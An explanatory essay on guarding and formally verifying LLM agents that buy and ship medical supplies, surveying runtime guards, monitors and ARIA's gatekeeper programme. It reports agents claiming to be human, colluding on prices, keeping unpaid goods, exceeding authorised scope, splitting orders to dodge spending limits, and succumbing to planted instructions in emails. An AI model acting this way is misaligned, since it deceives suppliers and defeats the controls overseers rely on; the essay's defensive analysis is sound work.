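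Experiments in real shops are harder to interpret. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first the agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The second phase went better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

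Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April 2026, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The agent chose the stock and hired two employees, but scheduled nobody for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

An AI-run store in San Francisco was down to $60,000 by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of a nearly empty shop where sales were far below the cost of running the model. But the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If it comes out of the same budget, rent could account for most of the loss, and a human manager would have had to pay it too.

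The reporter also found that people still had to approve the agent's decisions, so the shop isn't a clean test of an agent acting alone. Andon Labs put another agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a more favourable account of that trial after two weeks, which is too short a time to reveal a rare mistake.

### Why the earlier proofs do not cover the model

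The distributor could prove properties of its reorder program, its truck reservations and, with more effort, a small learned policy. A natural next step would be to try the same with the language model inside the purchasing agent.

Unlike the reorder program, which reads two numbers, the agent reads emails. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible 200-word emails. Most are nonsense, but a proof about every input has to cover them too. A verifier can group similar temperatures or stock levels and prove something about the whole group. Grouping similar texts this way is much harder, because adding the word "not" can reverse an order's meaning.

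Some of the emails will also come from people trying to get something out of the agent. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a vending agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. The agent had started with $1,000 and also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but a proof would have to show that no possible email could succeed.

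Size is another obstacle. Even the small network that ordered platelets, with roughly 140,000 adjustable numbers, could be difficult to verify for every input. Qwen-3 4B, which is small for a language model, has about four billion, nearly 30,000 times as many. It also has to run again for each word, or part of a word, that it writes.

Even an unlimited verifier would need a specification, and nobody has a formal statement of what a good purchasing agent does. The instructions given to agents in Vending-Bench 2 come close, since they say that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. But an agent proven to maximise this balance could still lie to its suppliers.

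Adding "don't deceive suppliers" to the specification doesn't help much, because a verifier needs a definition of deception that it can apply to any email. Agents can also break rules that no one thought to write down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that competing agents began to coordinate prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In a real market, such an agreement could break competition law even if every price on the machine looked reasonable.

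The distributor can easily formalise narrower rules, such as "never order more than 5,000 boxes". But a language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. In the simplest version, every word in the vocabulary has some chance of being picked, however small. The model could therefore write an order for 50,000 boxes, so nobody can prove that it never will.

Verification can handle randomness, as the platelet check did with random demand. But for the agent, a probabilistic model checker would need the probability of each possible order after each possible email. Making the model always choose the most likely word would remove the random sampling, but the model would still make mistakes.

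Finally, a proof about a network covers only one set of weights, and the model's supplier can replace them. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Vending-Bench 2, $1,947 less than Opus 5. The difference is smaller than the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it could be chance, but a buyer can't assume that an update makes an agent better at every job. With a closed model, the distributor never sees the weights, so it can't give them to a verifier.

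The distributor could instead run a model with published weights, such as Qwen-3 4B, and freeze it. That solves the update problem, but the distributor would miss later improvements. It would also still have to control everything around the model, including its instructions and the data it receives. In the beer game, rewording one sentence of the instructions cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, but made almost no difference to newer models. The more advanced models did worse with five weeks of demand history and an analysis than with the current week's demand alone. Even an extra column in a report can therefore change what an agent orders.

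### Will better models make proof unnecessary?

One can object that this effort addresses a temporary problem. Companies don't prove theorems about their human buyers, and it seems odd to ask more of an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the buyers do.

The experiments partly support this view. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced costs in the beer game by 70%. The cheapest model in the table is also the steadiest, and the leader in Vending-Bench 2 has a smaller margin relative to its average than Claude Opus 5. For drafting emails, a better model is probably worth more than any proof, since a person reads the draft and nobody can formally define a good email.

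Now suppose a new model makes one bad order in a million instead of one in 10,000. The distributor would have a bad order about every three years instead of every ten days, which might well be good enough. But a lower error rate takes longer to confirm by testing. To confirm this one with 95% confidence, the distributor would need three million orders without a bad one. At 1,000 orders a day, this takes more than eight years, and the supplier will have replaced the model long before then.

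The comparison with human buyers also leaves out the risk of many agents making the same mistake at once. Human buyers tend to make different mistakes at different times, but if ten distributors use the same model, one confusing notice from a manufacturer could lead all ten to order too much on the same morning.

A more capable model does not necessarily keep to its limits either. GPT-6 Sol earned more than almost any other model, but it also kept goods it hadn't paid for. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

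Companies limit what human buyers can spend rather than relying on trust alone. A junior buyer might be allowed to sign for up to £5,000, and the bank refuses a payment without a second signature. These limits work even if nobody understands how the buyer thinks. The same approach seems right for a generative agent, so a guarantee should apply to the system around the model. The model can write any text, as long as it can spend money or move stock only through tool calls that other software controls.

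That software can check each action before it is carried out. If it had restricted the vending agent to buying from a list of snacks and drinks, it would have blocked any request for a PlayStation.

Such a check would not have helped on the San Francisco shop's opening day, because the agent's mistake was an omission and there was no action to refuse. To catch it, a program would have had to examine the whole plan and work out that the shop would be open on Saturday morning with nobody in it. The distributor therefore needs to check both each action and the whole plan with its consequences.

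## Enforcing rules on each action an agent takes

The distributor's guard sits between the purchasing agent and the software that places orders. Suppose the agent reads an email about a coming price rise and proposes to buy 600 boxes of gloves at £15 a box from supplier S-114.

1. The guard holds the tool call. It refuses any call with a missing field or an impossible value, such as a negative quantity.
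2. It looks up the facts that the rules need in the distributor's own records. The quality team's list shows whether S-114 is an approved supplier, and the ledger shows how much the distributor has already spent there.
3. It evaluates the rules on those facts.
4. It permits the order, refuses it and gives the reason, or passes it to a buyer for approval.
5. It records the decision and, later, whether the supplier accepted the order.

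The guard ignores what the agent writes about the supplier's status and any claim in the email that the purchasing manager has already agreed. The same rules therefore still apply after the vendor replaces the model.

The guard should also refuse an order when it can't find a fact it needs to check a rule. For example, a rule might forbid orders from suppliers on the suspended list. If the list fails to load and the program treats it as empty, every suspended supplier will pass the check.

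### Three purchasing rules

The first rule requires a buyer's approval for any order above £10,000. The guard calculates the total by multiplying the quantity by the price in the supplier's contract, not by a price the agent provides. The gloves cost £9,000, so the order passes this rule.

The second rule allows orders only from approved suppliers. The guard compares supplier numbers, because two companies can have almost the same name.

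The third rule applies if the agent can also release batches from the warehouse. No batch may leave before the quality team has cleared it. In temporal logic, with ◆ for "at some earlier moment", a first attempt is

□ (release(b) → ◆ cleared(b))

The letter b stands for the same batch on both sides, so clearing batch 7 doesn't release batch 8. But suppose the quality team clears batch 7 on Monday, it warms to 9°C on Tuesday and the agent proposes to release it on Wednesday. The formula allows this, because somebody did clear the batch earlier. The corrected rule uses S, for "since":

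□ (release(b) → (¬excursion(b) S cleared(b)))

It requires an earlier clearance with no temperature excursion since then. (Every batch gets its first clearance on arrival.)

| Proposed action | What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Buy gloves for £9,000 from S-114 | Approved supplier | Permit |
| Buy gloves for £18,000 from S-114 | Approved supplier, over the limit | Ask a buyer |
| Buy insulin for £400 from S-960 | Not on the list | Refuse |
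| Release batch 7 | Cleared on Monday, excursion on Tuesday | Refuse |

When a buyer approves an order, the approval should cover that exact order and work only once. Otherwise the agent could get approval for 1,200 boxes and then order 2,000.

### Why a spending limit needs a memory

The agent can bypass the buyer in the table's second row by placing two orders for £9,000 each, which both pass without anyone seeing them. It can do this without any bad intent. If the guard's reply includes the rule that orders above £10,000 need approval, splitting the order is an obvious way to finish the task.

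The distributor can add a cumulative limit of £15,000 per supplier in any 24 hours. The guard adds each new order to the total it has permitted for that supplier in the previous 24 hours. The first order, for £9,000, passes. The second would bring the total to £18,000, so the guard sends it to a buyer. A program that checks only the current order cannot treat the two differently, because they are identical.

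Someone still has to decide which orders to add together. Two £9,000 orders placed 25 hours apart pass, and so do two placed on the same day with different suppliers. A weekly limit for each product would catch both pairs, but it would also send ordinary orders to a buyer more often.

Simultaneous orders cause another problem. Suppose the distributor has spent £9,000 with a supplier today, and two copies of the agent each propose an order for £5,000. If the guard checks both orders before recording either, it calculates a total of £14,000 for each and permits both, which brings the actual total to £19,000. The two trucks collided for the same reason, because both checked that the cell was free before either moved into it.

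*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that avoids this by recording a reservation before the action runs. When the guard checks the second order, it counts the first, even if the supplier hasn't replied. If the supplier's system never replies, the reservation stays in place, so the agent can't simply order again. But an order lost on the way still uses up £5,000 of the limit until somebody investigates.

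### Rules about where information came from

Suppose the agent also pays invoices, and an approved supplier's invoice arrives by email with a new bank account number. The three rules would allow the payment because the supplier and the amount are correct. The problem is that the account number comes from an email instead of the supplier's record.

FORGE, the guard that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can apply rules to the origin of information. It keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with a link from each event to the later ones that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule for payments could look like this:

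```
Untrusted(e) :- Email(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Deny(a)      :- Payment(a), Untrusted(a).
```

The first line marks every email as untrusted. The second marks an event as untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event, and the third blocks any untrusted payment. If one agent reads the invoice and passes the account number to a second agent, which prepares the payment, the guard traces the payment back to the email and blocks the payment.

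This version would block nearly everything. A language model's output may depend on anything it has read, so after the agent reads one email, every payment it makes is untrusted. A better rule would check the particular piece of information, for example whether the account number matches the one in the supplier's record.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this difference on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some documents contain planted instructions. Without FORGE, an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 83.7% of the ordinary tasks. It completed 33.2% under a strict rule about untrusted content and 62.5% under rules based on each action and its details. Each set of rules reduced the success rate of the planted instructions from 14.1% to below 1%. The narrower rules seem clearly better for an agent that regularly reads email, although the agent still completed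 about a quarter fewer tasks with them than without FORGE.

FORGE also works across several agents. In one test, five agents researched the side effects of medicines and needed a supervisor's approval before reading official drug labels. FORGE reduced the number of unapproved accesses in 15 trials from 40 to zero. The final answers were correct in every trial, with or without it. The average trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, because agents had to ask for approval after a refusal and try again.

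### Checking the order of events with a solver

Companies increasingly give agents *skills*, packages of instructions and tools with rules written in ordinary language. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate these rules into temporal statements. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks the agent's recorded actions against them.

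Suppose the record contains three events: clear batch 7, release batch 7, release batch 8. The simpler version of the clearance rule requires each release to have an earlier clearance for the same batch. The release of batch 7 meets this condition, but the recorded events contradict the rule because no event clears batch 8 before its release. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction, which identifies the release of batch 8 as the event to block.

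Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. AgentSpec and Progent, two guards that mostly check the pending action alone, caught 34 and 40, respectively. Progent also wrongly flagged 47 of the rule-abiding runs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model used to classify each run from its full record, caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5.

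VIGIL's mistakes came from its records and its translations of rules. In one case, an agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL missed this violation because its record showed only that the script ran. One false alarm came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

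A false alarm rate of 10% would be too high for the distributor. A person would have to review about 100 of its 1,000 daily orders, which would take five hours at three minutes each. If one order in 10,000 is bad, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine, and staff would probably stop reading the alarms carefully. Three hand-written purchasing rules should cause far fewer false alarms than the mixed collection of translated rules in this test.

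### Proving that the guard follows its own rules

A guard is also a program and can have bugs. For example, a programmer implementing "since" could easily check only the most recent event. Batch 7 would then pass if an unrelated temperature reading followed its excursion.

LEANGUARD rules out this kind of mistake. Sankar and colleagues wrote the program that makes the decisions and a separate temporal-logic definition of what the rules mean, then used the proof checker Lean to prove that the two agree for every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built, so the guard doesn't need a new proof for each order.

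The program permits an action only if all of these hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of action.
- The action meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No prohibition applies to it.
- The guard evaluated the relevant rules without an error.

For the distributor, a general permission to buy medical supplies could never override the requirement that the supplier be approved. The proof doesn't show that £10,000 is a sensible limit or that the supplier list is up to date.

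The three systems offer rather different guarantees:

| | What is guaranteed | What has to be true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | An action never runs if the rules deny it. This follows from the design, without a machine-checked proof of the code. | Every relevant action passes through the guard, and the recorded events, identities and links are correct. | Median below 1 millisecond per decision |
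| VIGIL | The solver reports a violation exactly when the recorded events break the translated rule. | The record is complete and the translation is correct. | 4.38 seconds per run on average, of which the solver takes 0.27 |
| LEANGUARD | The decision program agrees with its temporal logic for every history, by machine-checked proof. | Every consequential action passes through the guard, and the records are correct. | Not reported for the live check |

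Most of VIGIL's delay comes from translating the rules, and a company could store the translation and reuse it. Even without reuse, 4.38 seconds for each of the distributor's daily orders would total 73 minutes of computing, and no supplier would notice the delay. The time agents spend responding to refusals can matter more than the time the check takes. In a small test of FORGE's rules against leaking documents, the average task took between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with FORGE and 5.3 seconds without it.

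LEANGUARD has the strongest proof, but I would not choose a guard on that basis alone. All three guarantees fail if orders can bypass the guard, for example if the agent has a password for the supplier's website.

### Can the agent still finish its work?

Two studies reach very different conclusions about how much work an agent still completes under a guard.

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. They used five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, for a total of 1,390 runs per setting. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of the runs. With LEANGUARD they carried out none, because the guard lets through only what the rules allow. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when each refusal came with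 the broken rule and a hint, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when the guard refused without explanation, and this drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

"No significant change" doesn't rule out a loss. In the shop, success fell by 7.9 percentage points even with hints. The guard also stopped 72 calls through no fault of the agents, because the software connecting the guard to the benchmark had a problem with the precision of prices.

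An earlier study tested a guard on τ-bench, the predecessor of this benchmark. The guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the *verifier tax*, and they caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs to be replicated.

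The two results use different measures, since Sankar and colleagues report success and safety separately, but this can't account for the gap. Even if we exclude every LEANGUARD run that a language model judge either flagged as a possible violation or didn't assess, the agents still completed more than 60% of tasks.

Feedback doesn't seem to explain much either, because LEANGUARD's agents completed 68.9% of tasks without any hints. Model size also doesn't seem to explain much, at least within the range that Sankar and colleagues tested, because their smallest model completed 41.4% of tasks with bare refusals.

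The rules may explain more. A single unsafe action that gets past the guard makes the whole task unsafe. If a guard has a 94% chance of blocking each unsafe action and an agent attempts ten in a task, at least one gets through 46% of the time. An agent would have to attempt about 48 unsafe actions per task for these misses alone to leave fewer than 5% of tasks safe. Many tasks in the earlier study therefore probably failed for another reason, such as the agent never finding a permitted way to finish.

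I suspect the biggest difference is how often the rules blocked the agents. Only 2% of the unguarded runs in the LEANGUARD study contained a forbidden action that the researchers could confirm had taken effect, so the guard had little to disrupt. When the guard refused an action and the agent never corrected it, the agent completed only about 35% of tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder to begin with. If the agents in the earlier study met a refusal in nearly every task, a much lower success rate would not be surprising.

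A guard can also improve an agent's success rate. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which newer models have since replaced. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Most of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules has usually failed the task, but if FORGE blocks the cancellation, the agent can still succeed.

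This works only if a permitted alternative exists. In a separate test on simulated business software, LEANGUARD's agents were allowed to read records but not change them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. For the telephone company, whose tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%.

The distributor could face a similar problem if its only approved insulin supplier ran out of stock. An order from any other supplier would break a rule, and if the agent kept trying, the guard would keep refusing its orders while the store emptied. The guard should pass such a case to a buyer after the second or third refusal. Running last month's orders through the guard before switching it on would show how often it refuses sensible ones.

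The guard could also correct an order itself. Sankar and colleagues built a search for small changes that make a refused action acceptable, with a proof that the rules allow the result. For example, if an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the 70 to 40. It found a correction for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The researchers haven't yet used it with live agents. A smaller order would fit the budget but could leave a hospital short of insulin, so I would let the guard suggest the change to a buyer but not make it.

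### Records that a guard can rely on

All these guards depend on what the distributor records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence by running existing recordings of agents through a monitor that checks temporal rules. It did not test how live agents respond to being blocked.

The first rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. On the AgentDojo recordings, the rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which planted instructions had succeeded, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every payment, whether or not anyone would have approved it, just as a simple list of risky words would have.

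Adding a field for approvals wouldn't have helped, because the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of recorded conversations contain explicit permission before the agent changes something. The distributor's ordering process likewise needs a step where a buyer can reject an order.

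The recordings also lacked timestamps, which are necessary for checking many rules, such as one that makes an approval expire after 24 hours. In a constructed example, the monitor accepted an action taken 12 hours after the approval and rejected the same action taken 48 hours after it.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve things about every event: the time, who acted, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, the approval number, the session, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted. The distributor can easily store most of these when the agent places an order, but would find them very hard to reconstruct a month later.

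With better information, the monitor could apply more precise rules. For banking tasks, the researchers replaced "flag every unapproved payment" with "flag payments to anyone who doesn't appear in earlier account records". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But the new rule's reliability depends on how it defines an account record. The first version accepted any text in the right format, wherever it came from, and false information could defeat it in at least 94% of the runs it should have flagged. The second version accepted an account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This removed the weakness the researchers had tested without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

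The two versions gave identical results on recordings without false information, so a guard with either version would pass the distributor's ordinary acceptance tests. The guard is safer if it queries the supplier database directly than if it searches the agent's conversation for the answer. The agent also must not be able to edit the supplier list, the ledger or the clearance records, or it could make a forbidden order look permitted.

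### What a guard cannot do

A guard can enforce only rules that someone has written down. An experienced buyer may know that a certain supplier always delivers late in August, but without a rule about this, the guard will permit an order due that month. A guard also does little to check the content of messages. An agent that is allowed to email suppliers can misstate a competitor's price in a permitted email. Sankar and colleagues found the same limit in tasks where the harm lay only in the agent's reply. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of attempts to cause such harm only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

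A guard can't correct false records either. If a quality assessor means to clear batch 17 but enters batch 7, the guard will release batch 7 and hold back batch 17. This can happen even if the guard's decision program has been proved correct, and the log will show no broken rules.

Finally, permitted actions can add up to a harmful result. Suppose three approved suppliers each warn of a shortage of gloves, and the agent orders £9,000 worth from each. Each order is below £10,000, and no supplier's total reaches £15,000. All three deliveries arrive a week later and fill the loading bay, so a lorry carrying refrigerated insulin has to wait outside. A limit on total glove orders would have prevented this, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

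## Checking plans and their consequences before an agent acts

The guard was right to permit each of the three glove orders, but together they filled the loading bay. To prevent this, a program has to work out what happens when all the orders arrive. The distributor could let an optimiser choose, check the agent's whole procedure before it runs, or require proof about the consequences of the agent's actions.

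### Letting a solver decide

Suppose the language model now only forecasts demand, and an optimiser chooses the orders. The model reads the suppliers' emails about a glove shortage and enters its forecast in a fixed form. The optimiser then decides how many boxes to buy from each supplier, under the distributor's constraints. One constraint limits the total to 1,000 boxes of gloves a week, because that is all the bay has room for. When the agent chose the orders itself, it ordered 600 boxes from each of the three suppliers, or 1,800 in all. The optimiser plans all three orders together, so it can't exceed the limit.

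*Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations* (Jingar, 2026) proposes a design of this kind. A language model forecasts demand, ranks goals such as cost and reliability, and adds notes, for example that a route is risky. Fixed rules turn the notes into numbers, a program checks that the numbers are within set limits, and a conventional solver chooses the actions. If the model's output is inconsistent, the system queries it again or uses cautious default values.

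This confines the model's mistakes to the inputs, but they can still do a lot of damage. Jingar's formulation limits the probability of a stockout and treats demand as normally distributed around the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts that hospitals will need 3,000 boxes of insulin over the next three days, with a standard deviation of 200, and the distributor accepts a 0.1% chance of running out. The plan must then provide 3,000 + 3.09 × 200 ≈ 3,618 boxes. If the true standard deviation is 500, that stock has about an 11% chance of running out, over 100 times the limit. The plan is still feasible and optimal for the problem the solver received, and a solver certificate would confirm both.

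Jingar's evidence is weak. In simulated supply chains, the system cut total costs by 14.6%, compared with 9.2% and 5.8% for two other systems that use language models. One of those two is a text-mining workflow for financial analysis, and Jingar acknowledges that both mainly support analysis. Jingar didn't test the same solver with an ordinary statistical forecast, which would have been more useful because it would show whether the language model adds anything. Jingar also doesn't name the language model, describe the simulations or give margins of error.

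The system satisfied its safety constraints only 97.6% of the time and had a risk violation rate of 2.1%, although the paper's full title includes "Performance Guarantees". If that violation rate applied to each order, the distributor would have 21 violations a day. Jingar doesn't explain the failures. They may have come from demand or delays that differed from the inputs, since a solver shouldn't return a plan that breaks its constraints.

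A more basic problem is that the safety filter's risk score does not depend on the action being scored. The filter is meant to score each possible action and discard the dangerous ones, but the published formula contains only the variance of the forecast and the impact of current disruptions. Driving a lorry into a flood would get the same score as leaving it in a cold store, so the filter would accept both or reject both.

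The basic design still seems sensible for routine orders, as long as the model supplies only information that no database can provide. Bay capacity, contract prices and the list of approved suppliers should come directly from the distributor's records, and a program can compare each forecast with past sales.

### Checking the procedure before it runs

Some of the purchasing agent's work is hard to write as an optimisation problem. To handle an offer that arrives by email, the agent might follow this workflow:

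1. Read the email and record the supplier, product, quantity and price.
2. Look up the supplier and record whether it is approved.
3. Compare the price with the contract.
4. Place the order, provided that the supplier is approved and the price matches.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows with Lean, the proof checker that LEANGUARD also uses. The library first checks the workflow's structure, for example that every step is reachable and that no step reads a value that nothing has produced. Next, a language model turns each step's instructions into preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. Deleting step 2 makes the check fail at step 4, because no earlier step then establishes that the supplier is approved.

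The check also covers the information available to each step. In one software repair workflow, the step that tested the repair needed evidence from the step that made it, but ran without access to the earlier conversation. A person reading the instructions could easily miss this, because the instructions referred to the earlier results as if they were available.

The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. As they write it, it requires only that a successful outcome be possible, not that every run produce one. The proof therefore shows only that a workflow can succeed, and it remains valid even if some runs fail. If each of the four steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 96% of the time, and about 39 of the distributor's 1,000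 daily orders go wrong.

A further check compares a finished run with the postconditions and identifies the step that failed, though the order may already have gone out by then. It uses Lean for precise conditions, ordinary programs for some others, and a language model to judge conditions stated only in words.

To test whether workflows that pass the check perform better, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows. For each of two kinds of task, they picked three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. On 50 hard software repairs, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 36.6% and the failing ones 27.5%.

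With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good workflow could account for much of a gap between the groups. Careful writing may also help a workflow pass the check and, separately, help it perform better. Even the workflows that passed failed on four in ten repairs, so a pass is a sign of quality but far from a guarantee. None of the tasks involved purchasing or logistics.

The team also used the results of failed runs to revise the workflows, which solved another 7.5% of the repairs. But the revised workflows retried the same problems with help from the test results, and a purchasing agent that has ordered the wrong insulin usually can't take the order back and try again.

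The researchers reviewed the 1,460 conditions that the language model had written and found 36 errors (2.5%). Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. However, all 36 errors made a condition too weak, which can let an unsafe workflow pass. For example, if the model omitted the requirement for an approved supplier in step 4, the workflow would pass even without step 2.

### One reroute under a gatekeeper

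A consistent workflow can still send vaccines on a journey that ruins them. ARIA's gatekeeper is meant to prevent this by requiring a verifier to use a world model to prove that an action's consequences meet the specification.

Suppose a lorry has been on the road for 60 hours, with vaccines in packaging that protects them for 96, when traffic at the border ahead slows down. The distributor's world model, which could be a Petri net, contains the lorry's position, the 36 hours of protection left, past queues at the border, nearby cold stores and stock held elsewhere. It gives these results for three possible actions:

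| Action | What could go wrong | Chance of spoilage | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the route, with 18 hours of driving left | The queue lasts more than 18 hours | 2% | £0 |
| Use another crossing, with 30 hours of driving | Delays add more than 6 hours | 0.3% | £800 |
| Drive 5 hours to a cold store and send replacement vaccines | The packaging fails early | 0.02% | £3,000 |

If the batch is worth £50,000, an optimiser that minimises the sum of expected loss and extra cost chooses the other crossing, at £950, over staying on the route (£1,000) or using the cold store (£3,010).

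The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of spoilage, so the verifier rejects both that choice and staying on the route. The cold store meets this limit, but the plan must also satisfy the other rules. The specification forbids the system to take the nearest replacement stock, which is reserved for a hospital with a higher priority. The controller therefore has to send vaccines from a second depot, and this plan passes.

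ARIA's programme has also proposed limiting the harm that an AI system causes, meaning harm that would not have happened if the system had done nothing. Switching to the other crossing reduces the chance of spoilage from 2% to 0.3%. But if the two routes' delays are unrelated, nearly all the remaining spoilage would happen on journeys where the original queue would have been short, so by this definition the system would have caused it. A 0.1% limit on caused harm would therefore rule out the safer route. If there were no cold store within reach, the lorry would have to stay in the queue and accept the 2% risk, because doing nothing never counts as causing harm. This is a further reason for the distributor to set a fixed limit on the total risk.

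### Why the proof is about a controller

The gatekeeper in this example checked a single decision. ARIA describes a more ambitious proof that covers a trained controller, and therefore every decision the controller would make in situations the world model allows.

Checking every possible situation can be feasible if the controller has a narrow job. Suppose it reads only the lorry's position, the temperature and the hours of protection left, and chooses among four actions. With 50 positions, 13 temperatures and 96 possible values for the hours, there are 62,400 situations, and a computer could run the controller on all of them. A purchasing agent that reads emails has far too many possible inputs for this.

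In the original programme thesis, first published in February 2024, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, proposed certifying a special-purpose controller rather than a general language model as it stands. Large models would help experts write the world model and search for proofs, which a small, verified program would check. The controller would be a separate copy of a large model, trained further and perhaps compressed to make it easier to verify. Its guarantee would cover a limited period, and a backup controller would handle situations in which verification fails.

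If the distributor wants its general-purpose agent to suggest reroutes, it can instead run a verifier on each suggestion. Dalrymple's thesis includes this option, which requires a verifier fast enough to keep up with the operation. A lorry in a queue can wait a few minutes for an answer. The agent might also fail to detect the delay and suggest nothing, so the verifier should check the current plan regularly, for example every 15 minutes.

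### What ARIA's programme has shown so far

The programme described in the 2024 thesis aimed to demonstrate, in at least one narrow area, an AI system that was more effective and more robust than existing operations. Supply chain management was one possible area. One part of the programme was to train a controller with a proven limit on its risk and show, in simulation, that it outperformed controllers without such a limit. Another was to persuade an organisation to use such a system in production.

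In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple made this decision because leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead build more general tools for modelling and proof, and his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

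Ammann, his successor as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to these tools. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, though supply chains remain a possible application. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The change is understandable, but it removed the work meant to show that a certified controller can compete with an uncertified one. Better language models may make this easier, but until somebody builds and tests such a controller for a supply chain, the distributor has only a forecast that it will work.

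ARIA's supply chain report describes pilots planned with multinational companies for 2026. That report, Ammann's thesis and the ARIA SgAI Notebook's post on supply chains give no pilot results. Early pilots may not test a gatekeeper, because ARIA expects companies to begin by combining their data and documenting how they make decisions. Companies would then add monitoring, forecasts and recommendations that people approve, and automate decisions last. A pilot that reduced waste by warning staff about delays would be useful to the company, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone can certify a controller.

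### Translating ordinary language into formal statements

The solver, the workflow check and the gatekeeper all depend on formal statements that someone has translated from ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the bottleneck for safe agents. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, were correct.

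The benchmark comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), so its figures are for models that are now more than two years old. With no extra training for the task, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a problem that a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%.

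About 70% of GPT-4o's translations were therefore solvable but wrong. Suppose a manager writes, "Take batch 7 to the hospital and keep batch 8 refrigerated," and the model omits the refrigeration requirement from its translation. The planner then produces a plan that delivers batch 7 and leaves batch 8 on a warm loading bay. A plan validator accepts this plan because it meets the translated goal.

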